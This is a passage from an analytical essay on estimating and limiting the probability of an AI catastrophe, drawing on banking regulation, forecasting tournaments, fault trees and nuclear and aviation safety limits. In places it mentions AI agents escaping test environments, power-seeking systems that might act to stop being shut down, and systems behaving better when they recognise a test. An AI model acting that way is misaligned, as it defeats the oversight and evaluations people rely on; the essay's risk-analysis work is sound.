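| $50 trillion | $100 million | About $25 trillion |

A manager whose bonus depends on keeping value at risk low could therefore take on any number of dangers just rarer than the cut-off. Expected shortfall closes that loophole. But a company worth $500 billion that counts only its own losses would stop at the second row, even if the accident cost society $50 trillion.

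Bank regulators made this change after the 2008 financial crisis, when some banks lost heavily on securities whose risks they had measured badly. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted expected shortfall in January 2016 for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in prices. Its summary *The market risk framework* (2019) says expected shortfall makes up for value at risk's failure to capture extreme losses. Banks could still use their own models to measure market risk, under tighter supervision.

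The Basel Committee was harsher on models of operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed systems and similar events. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank could use its own model to estimate the operational loss it would exceed only one year in 1,000, and hold capital to match. In March 2016, the committee proposed ending this option (Basel Committee, 2016). It judged the modelling too complex, and said the approach had produced excessive variation between banks and too little capital at some of them. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that the range of modelling practices had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios.

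The replacement is a formula based on the size of a bank's business and its past losses. The final version, of December 2017, lets national regulators decide whether to use the loss data, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. The United States has not yet finalised its version. In March 2026, its regulators proposed a standard charge based on business volume, according to the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026). On December 1, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman told Congress to expect final rules shortly but gave no date, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports.

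Regulators kept models for market risk and dropped them for operational risk, which makes some sense because markets produce new prices every day, while a bank suffers few enormous frauds. The committee decided that a bank should not set its own capital requirement with a model that outsiders could not easily compare with other banks' models, when a lower estimate would save the bank money. It did not decide that all modelling of rare losses is worthless. An AI developer that estimates its own chance of causing a catastrophe has the same incentive to produce a low estimate, and much less data.

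Risk managers can reply that they use stress tests as well as value at risk. In a stress test, a regulator describes a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with collapsing house prices, and calculates whether each bank would still have enough capital, without having to estimate how likely the scenario is. US regulators still rely heavily on these tests, and the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes in September to make them more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile.

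An AI developer could run a similar test by assuming, for example, that a model has escaped its control and checking whether staff could shut it down. This would find weaknesses that no probability estimate would show, but only in scenarios that someone has thought of. A bank also passes its test by having enough capital to absorb the loss, whereas no reserve could absorb the loss of civilisation. For the worst scenarios, a stress test is therefore useful only for finding ways to prevent them.

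### Averages when losses have heavy tails

Expected loss and expected shortfall are both averages, and for some patterns of loss an average does not exist. Losses have a heavy tail when the few largest account for much of the total. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss that counts and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly larger losses become rare. Multiplying x by ten makes a loss above it 100 times less likely if α is 2, but only ten times less likely if α is 1.

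When α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. We can see why by dividing the losses into bands, from $1 million to $10 million, from $10 million to $100 million and so on without end. With α at 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the average as the band before, and the total settles at 2m. With α at 1, each band adds the same amount, about 2.3m, so the total grows without limit. With α below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

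A real loss record always has an average, but under these conditions the average keeps rising as the record gets longer. When α is 0.5, a record with ten times as many losses typically has an average about ten times as high. A company that used its past average to budget for future losses would usually set aside too little.

No real loss can be infinite, because there is only so much to lose. The true average is therefore finite, but it depends heavily on the largest possible loss. With α at 0.5, raising that maximum a hundredfold raises the average about tenfold, and a record of small accidents gives no information about the maximum.

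Averages can mislead even when they exist. With α at 1.1, the average loss is 11 times the minimum, and half of that average comes from losses more than 1,000 times the minimum. Only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. A company with 200 losses on record would have roughly a 90% chance of never having seen one, in which case its records would omit the losses that account for half the average.

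Statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate the risk of rare, extreme losses. For a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, so an analyst can fit a curve to the largest losses on record and extend it to losses larger than any so far. Engineers use this method to decide how high to build sea defences, and it works much better than an average or a bell curve.

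However, it needs a reasonable number of large losses, all from a process that stays roughly the same. Suppose an analyst fits a power law to the 20 largest losses and estimates its exponent, α, at 1.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6. At 1.6 the average loss is less than three times the minimum, and at 0.6 there is no finite average. Even 20 comparable losses would be hard to find for AI, because a chatbot accident in 2023 and an accident with a team of autonomous agents in 2026 hardly come from the same process. Nobody has enough data to tell which exponent describes AI losses, or whether they follow a power law.

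### Learning from years without a catastrophe

Frontier AI has not yet caused a civilisational catastrophe, but its record is too short to justify much comfort.

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, and each year is independent, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten years, this is 5% when p is about 26%, so ten years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly chances above about 26%. For longer records, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of years. A century without a catastrophe lowers it to about 3%. To support a claim that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

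These are upper limits, and the true chance could be far lower. Someone who started out thinking every value of p equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, put the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 12. Other starting assumptions would give different answers, because ten years of data are too few to outweigh them.

Other industries address this by pooling data. A thousand similar factories can provide 30,000 factory-years of data in three decades, and airlines can draw on millions of flights a year. Frontier AI developers can pool data on small failures in the same way. But accident-free years with a weak model are poor evidence about the safety of a much stronger one, and data on global catastrophes can't be pooled because there is only one world to observe.

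Safety engineers also learn from near misses and precursors, events that would have led to an accident if other protections had also failed. Suppose a developer records 80 cases in a year in which an agent escapes its test environment, and finds that the remaining safeguards had a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each time. The yearly chance of a disaster by that route is then about 0.8%. The developer can use these cases to estimate the risk even though no disaster has occurred, and to identify which safeguard to repair.

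The 1 in 10,000 figure is the weak part of this calculation. Having 80 escapes without a disaster shows only that the chance of disaster per escape is probably below 3.7%, and at that rate 80 escapes a year would make a disaster almost certain. To justify a lower figure, the developer has to test the remaining safeguards or model how they might fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that people struggle to tell one low probability from another and that rare-event predictions are hard to validate. The developer also needs a list of the possible routes to disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound their failure modes, but developers of general-purpose AI cannot.

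Near-miss analysis still seems one of the better methods available, provided developers report near misses. Aviation has long recorded incidents systematically. Voluntary AI incident databases imitate this practice, but Ziosi and colleagues note that these databases do not work well together.

### Would anyone be here to see a worse record?

A clean record may be even weaker evidence if only survivors can examine it. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way people come to observe something distorts what they observe. *Observer selection effects*, from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, gives an everyday example. If one of two queues takes twice as long as the other, someone who repeatedly picks between them at random spends two thirds of their waiting time in the slower one.

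Scientists use the past frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars to estimate the risk of extinction from them. But the past we observe can't include an event that wiped out our ancestors, because we wouldn't exist to observe it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur.

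If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of sterilisation before intelligent life could evolve, about 500 would survive, and the inhabitants of every one would find no sterilising event in their past. If the chance were 1%, about 990 would survive, and their inhabitants would find no such event either. On this view, the inhabitants cannot tell from their planet's past whether the chance was 50% or 1%.

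*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* argues that there is no such bias. In the planet example, a given planet is about twice as likely to have inhabitants at a 1% risk as at a 50% risk, so one could argue that the inhabitants' existence is evidence that the risk is low. The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

A more practical objection is that the shadow hides only events that would have left no observers. Scientists can estimate the rate of large asteroid impacts from the craters left by smaller ones on Earth and from craters on the Moon, where no one's survival was at stake. Similarly, a serious but limited AI accident would leave people to study it.

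The dispute over survivorship bias makes little difference for AI at present. Even without that bias, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above 26%. The bias matters more for the argument that extinction must be very unlikely because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. That argument is a poor guide to AI risk anyway, because frontier AI did not exist for almost all of that time.

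### Accepting a small risk again and again

A 1% yearly chance of ruin becomes about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century, because the chance of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly chance. Companies usually assess risk over a year or a planning period, so a 1% chance can look tolerable, especially beside a large expected profit.

Expected value can hide a high chance of ruin. Suppose an activity makes a society 10% richer each year but has a 1% yearly chance of destroying it. The expected gain is nearly 9% a year, so the activity looks worthwhile at every review. After a century, the society's expected wealth is about 5,000 times its starting wealth. That average combines a 37% chance of being almost 14,000 times richer with a 63% chance of having nothing.

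An investor can accept odds like these by putting a little money into each of 100 companies. If one goes bankrupt, the investor still has the other 99, and the failed company's staff and customers can go elsewhere. Humanity has only one civilisation, so it can't spread its risk this way. Whether any gain would justify the gamble depends on which decision rule is used, and the precautionary principle is only one option.

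Defenders of enterprise risk management can fairly answer that the 63% figure holds only if nobody acts to reduce the risk for a century. The method includes monitoring and revision, and safeguards might improve. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total over all future years is only about 2%. If it halves every ten years, the total is about 18%. A board that approves 1% every year without adding up the years is using the method badly, like a company that multiplies category numbers on a poorly designed matrix. The board can fix this by setting a limit for the whole period and working back to the yearly figure.

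Another reply is to focus on limiting the damage. In *The Infinite Surface*, Yee-Sobraques (2026) argues that companies cannot list all the ways AI might be used to attack them, and should measure how fast they can contain an attack. This is sensible for data theft and fraud, which a company can survive many times. It would also help against an escaped AI agent, if the company noticed in time. But humanity could not recover from a single failure to contain an existential catastrophe, so the chance of that failure still has to be extremely low.

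The acceptable yearly risk depends on the limit for the whole period. To keep the risk of catastrophe over a century to 1%, the yearly chance must stay at about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. To confirm from its safety record alone that it had met that target, a developer would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

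## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

An AI developer can't work out the probability of a catastrophe from a safety record only a few years long. It can instead ask subject experts or forecasters with good track records, or it can break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine them. Surveys and forecasting contests have produced estimates that differ more than a hundredfold for the same event. The step-by-step method has progressed furthest for cyberattacks and much less for loss of control over AI systems.

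### What 272 experts expect by 2030

In late 2025, an MIT-led team recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and asked them about 24 categories of AI risk, from lost privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

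For each category they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once on the assumption that nobody added new AI safeguards, and again on the assumption that companies and governments made cost-effective efforts. These are some of the average probabilities for the catastrophic level:

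| Risk category | No new safeguards | Cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Racing between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 categories had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With new safeguards, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

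But the survey defined "catastrophic" broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. An expert who expected a very expensive run of cyberattacks and one who expected an engineered pandemic could both have answered 20%. The financial threshold was one hundredth of the $10 trillion loss that Bostrom and Ćirković gave as an example of a global catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues had first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

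The survey also had no question about the combined chance of the 18 catastrophes, which is hard to work out from the separate figures. The categories overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon fits two of them), and one event could set off several others, so the risks are not independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

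The averages in the table are means, which a few high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is about 10%, though none of them gave an answer close to that. The experts in this survey disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the means could be misleading in this way. Some experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only their own specialities, with as few as 34 people answering for one category. People who study a danger professionally probably worry about it more than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

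### Experts against forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had already compared the two groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about politics and economics over a year or two.

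Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasons. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers scored long-range forecasts partly by how well each person predicted what the other participants would say. This rewards careful attention to other people's views, but it measures accuracy only if the group is roughly right. Hadshar, in an account written with the Institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

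| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' 0.35% estimate for 2030 is far below the later survey's 21%, but the experts were considering a catastrophe affecting a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, rather than one million. They also gave their estimate before ChatGPT came out.

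Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that AI would have little reason to hunt down remote communities, and that people would defend themselves. Their opponents replied that an AI system might act first to stop anyone shutting it down, and might need to succeed only once. Four months of debate changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about distant dates, when they would not face embarrassment for being wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the dispute may be about catastrophes in general.

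Some of the short-range forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the 172 questions. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

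Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy had no clear connection with their views on long-term risk, so these results don't show that the experts are right about extinction too. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

The mistakes about AI progress give the superforecasters some reason to raise their estimates. Those who answered a survey after the tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament. In the survey, they put it at 1% on the assumption that, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the economy to a similar degree. Someone who has been too sceptical about AI progress should probably move towards the second figure. This would not settle the disagreement with the experts,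 whose estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. Although the two groups had agreed on what they were predicting, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

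The wording of a question can make an even bigger difference. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, asking about extinction in odds rather than percentages lowered the estimates about a millionfold, according to a comment under its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An Institute staff member replied that this probably affected the tournament less, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts for 2100.

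### Fault trees and event trees

Meltdowns were too rare for nuclear engineers to estimate their probability reliably from past cases, so the engineers turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into chains of smaller events and combines their probabilities.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses its emergency cooling if both pumps fail or the power supply fails. If each pump fails in one emergency out of 100, independently of the other, both fail in one out of 10,000. If the power fails in one out of 1,000, the chance of losing the cooling is about 11 in 10,000.

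An event tree works forwards from an initial failure. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The cooling then fails with a probability of 0.0011, and if it does, the containment building leaks with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying the pipe-break frequency by these two probabilities gives a release of radiation about once in nine million years.

These figures are invented. The method is attractive because engineers can test pumps and power supplies many times and use the results to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. The estimate depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If both pumps came from one faulty batch, and the second failed in half the cases where the first did, the chance of losing the cooling would be 0.006, more than five times as high.

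The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Jackson and colleagues take it as a model in their September 2026 report, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk. But the 1975 study was possible because a reactor has parts such as pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains that an engineer can likewise draw a power grid as generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. An AI system might also fail in a way that nobody drew on the tree. The paper compares this to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

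The paper offers assessors a workbook. They go through a standard list of the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and of the parts of society it might affect, so that they don't miss less discussed dangers. They trace each danger forwards from the system to the harm, and backwards from the harm to what made it possible. Then they place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, which might each span a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions.

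A broad band is a sensible way to express a rough estimate, although it still depends on someone's judgement. The written assumptions behind it are probably more useful than the band, because an assessor who disagrees can identify the step they dispute, which isn't possible with a survey answer of 12%.

### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the method to produce numerical estimates. The project, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies is the best example because it is the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI.

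The team first described the scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through internet-facing software, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands money. The team arrived at its nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking a power plant, and those in which it expected AI to make little difference.

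The next step was to estimate a baseline without AI. The model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. To find the chance of success, it divides the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what intruders do, and multiplies together the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before. The data came from police, security companies and the press, mostly from before criminals made much use of AI. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed each baseline.

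To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team ranked the problems by difficulty and picked five from each set. It asked nine cybersecurity experts how each part of one of its nine risk models would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given problem and all the easier ones. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, and revise them after a discussion. Repeating this for the other eight risk models would have taken too long, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts and supply those estimates.

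Finally, a computer ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each part of the model from that expert's range, multiplied the values to get a yearly loss, and repeated this many times. The output is a spread of possible losses rather than one figure. A single draw with and without AI might look like this, in invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
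| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Yearly loss | $40 million | $79 million |

The total almost doubles, although no single line rises by more than a quarter. Murray and colleagues found similarly in their real models that no single factor drove the increase across the nine scenarios.

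Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI systems of October 2025. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had already left out scenarios in which it expected AI not to help attackers. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the model's ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very large losses that raised the average, so the method may account for part of the fall.

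The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing a step were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for something AI was supposed to increase, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

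Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The models are more useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI makes easier and where a defender should spend money first. Their results for current AI are also out of date. The best system they considered could solve only an eighth of the BountyBench problems, and less than a year later OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Their other results, which assume an AI system that can solve every problem in both of the problem sets they used, show considerably higher losses and are probably the better guide now.

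### Using evidence to check a threshold

A developer also has to decide whether an AI system has crossed a limit. Companies often define their limits for cyber risk with phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a system had reached such a limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating limits as probabilities and checking them with Bayesian networks.

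A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. New evidence about one part changes the probabilities in the connected parts. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its system gives real help to inexperienced hackers. It estimates the yearly chance of a major attack at 5% if the system does help and 1% if it doesn't, or 1.4% overall. The system then fails a test that is failed by 80% of systems that help hackers and 20% of those that don't. The chance that the system really helps hackers rises to 31%, and the yearly chance of a major attack rises to 2.2%, which would put the system over a 2% limit.

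The paper applies this approach to phishing. AI can write more convincing messages, tailor them to each victim and send more of them, but it can also help defenders block them. A network can include both effects, but a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and somebody has to estimate most of them.

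The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which model structure suits which AI risk. If two teams model the same danger in different ways, their answers are hard to compare. Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might move together, and one with ten inputs has 45. As with the two pumps from the same batch, ignoring these connections can make a disaster look much less likely than it is.

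### Loss of control has no baseline

SaferAI's method starts with the risk in a world without AI and then estimates how much AI adds. Records of that baseline exist for ransomware, because criminals were using it long before they had useful AI. No such records can exist for loss of control, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. The baseline is therefore zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero.

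The method also relies on evidence that is missing for loss of control. The steps in MITRE ATT&CK come from real intrusions, but nobody has seen an AI system take lasting control of anything important, so a list of steps for loss of control would be partly conjecture. A benchmark can show whether a system can break into a computer, but for loss of control, assessors also need to know whether it would do so, and a system might behave better if it recognised that it was being tested. Cybersecurity modellers can at least check their predictions against the next year's losses, although victims hide many attacks. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement among their experts about AI pursuing unintended goals than about subjects such as cybercrime, where people can draw on past cases.

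People have built event trees for loss of control anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Hadshar gives the four steps, each of which assumes the ones before:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building sufficiently capable AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
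| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause damage on this scale | 65% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 14%. The result would be 33% if every step were 15 percentage points higher, and 4% if every step were 15 points lower. The estimate is imprecise because each step is still a judgement, but breaking the question into steps shows where people disagree. For example, a sceptic who accepts every figure except the third, and puts that at 10%, gets about 3%.

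Near misses, such as agents escaping a test environment, give developers some data on the early steps towards a loss of control. Developers have no comparable data on the late steps, such as whether an escaped system could keep itself running while governments and companies tried to stop it. For now, any estimate of the probability of losing control is based on a few measurements and a great deal of opinion.

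### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low estimate has a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They had in mind cases such as the argument that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. A calculation might put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but that is the chance only if the calculation is sound. Their formula includes the possibility that it isn't:

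P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. If the argument is flawed, it no longer gives a reason to think the disaster won't happen, but that doesn't mean the disaster will happen.

Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk is 1%. The case where the analysis is sound adds 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is mistaken adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

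Refining the analysis until it gave an estimate of one in a trillion would therefore change almost nothing. The developer would do better to have outsiders look for mistakes or to find a second argument. If the second argument were equally strong and independent of the first, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 90 million. But independent arguments are hard to find when everyone uses the same tests and knows the same people.

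The formula has much less effect on high estimates. If an analysis gives a 10% risk but has an even chance of being worthless, in which case the real risk is 0.1%, the total is still about 5%. The formula also applies to the Institute's two groups. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12%, but allows a 5% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right, should raise the estimate to about 1.1%. A concerned person who gives the sceptics an even chance of being right should lower theirs from 20% to about 10%. These adjustments would reduce the gap between the groups from a factor of about 170 to about nine.

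Someone still has to choose P(not A) and P(X|not A), and there is rarely good data for either, so an optimist could pick values that make the correction negligible. In practice, the formula is most useful for rejecting implausibly low estimates. Nobody has shown that they can assess frontier AI with only one serious mistake per billion analyses, so no analysis can by itself justify a one-in-a-billion estimate unless the risk would be tiny even if the analysis were wrong.

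### Whether to give a number at all

One argument against publishing these probabilities is that people will forget how rough they are. A 21% chance of losses above $100 billion easily becomes "a one-in-five chance of catastrophe" in a headline. The public survey suggests that some people have no stable probability in mind and base their answers on cues in the question. For extinction, no feedback can show whose estimates to trust. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict unprecedented events. A company that has to report a number will also have a strong incentive to produce a low one, as the Basel Committee concluded about banks.

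People who refuse to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe still have to decide whether to accept the risk. A board that releases an AI system has judged the risk low enough, whether or not it wrote down a probability. If it only called a catastrophe "unlikely", one director may have meant one in 10 and another one in 10,000, and they could approve the release without discovering that they disagreed. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing figures they don't fully trust, since specific numbers let experts find exactly where they differ.

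The second argument is stronger, if the number comes with a definition, a range and reasons. A "10%" with no stated event or date is worse than a careful description in words. It also helps to ask how much a decision depends on the number. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. A board deciding whether to release a system might well choose differently at 0.12% than at 20%. It has to decide before anyone can show which estimate is closer.

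## How much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and who decides?

An estimated probability of catastrophe helps a board only if the board has a limit to compare it with. Aviation and nuclear power have had numerical limits for decades. In both industries, a public regulator sets the limits, and companies have to show that they meet them.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airliners, requires any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. A failure counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA allows failures that might kill or seriously injure a few people to be up to 100 times as frequent.

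The limit applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to a goal of less than one accident caused by an aircraft's systems, taken together, in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't show by testing alone that they meet the limit. They calculate the failure rate instead. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The FAA generally doesn't accept such a calculation on its own, because the inputs are uncertain. It also requires a design in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe. An AI developer could adopt this design rule without estimating any probabilities.

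Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses pairs of limits. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets an upper level of 1 in 10,000 and a lower level of 1 in a million for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site kills a given person living nearby. These figures cover all the facilities on a site combined. ONR took them from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, which explained its reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Both regulators also have limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and ONR's figures for these come from a draft revision of its principles published in July 2026.

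| Regulator | Risk | Unacceptable above | Regulator seeks little or no further reduction below |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Each type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | No figure |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public from an industrial activity | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| ONR | Death of a person off site from accidents at a nuclear site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
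| ONR (draft) | 100 or more deaths from accidents at a nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| HSE | 50 or more deaths in one accident at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure |

The British limits leave inspectors some discretion. ONR notes in the draft that its numbers have no legal status and that inspectors use them mainly to decide where to direct their attention. An old plant that exceeds an upper limit can keep running if its operator shows that no further improvement is practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk later. Otherwise, inspectors consider shutting it down.

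### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Even when a risk is below the upper limit, the company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

In its 2001 cost-benefit calculations, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, and a new valve would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent 0.1 deaths on average, a benefit of £100,000. The company would have to buy the valve if it cost £150,000, because that is more than the benefit but not grossly disproportionate to it. The company could refuse if the valve cost £10 million. The law doesn't say where between those prices the duty ends. Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it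 makes companies too cautious. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

ALARP would require a lot of an AI developer. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million would prevent 8,000 deaths a year on average, worth £8 billion a year at HSE's 2001 figure. But nobody could measure an improvement that small, so the developer and the regulator would probably argue about whether it existed. HSE avoids most such arguments by asking companies to follow established good practice, but frontier AI has little of that yet.

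### From 50 deaths to eight billion

Regulators often show their limits for large accidents on an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents may kill N or more people. The line slopes downwards, so the more people an accident would kill, the rarer it has to be.

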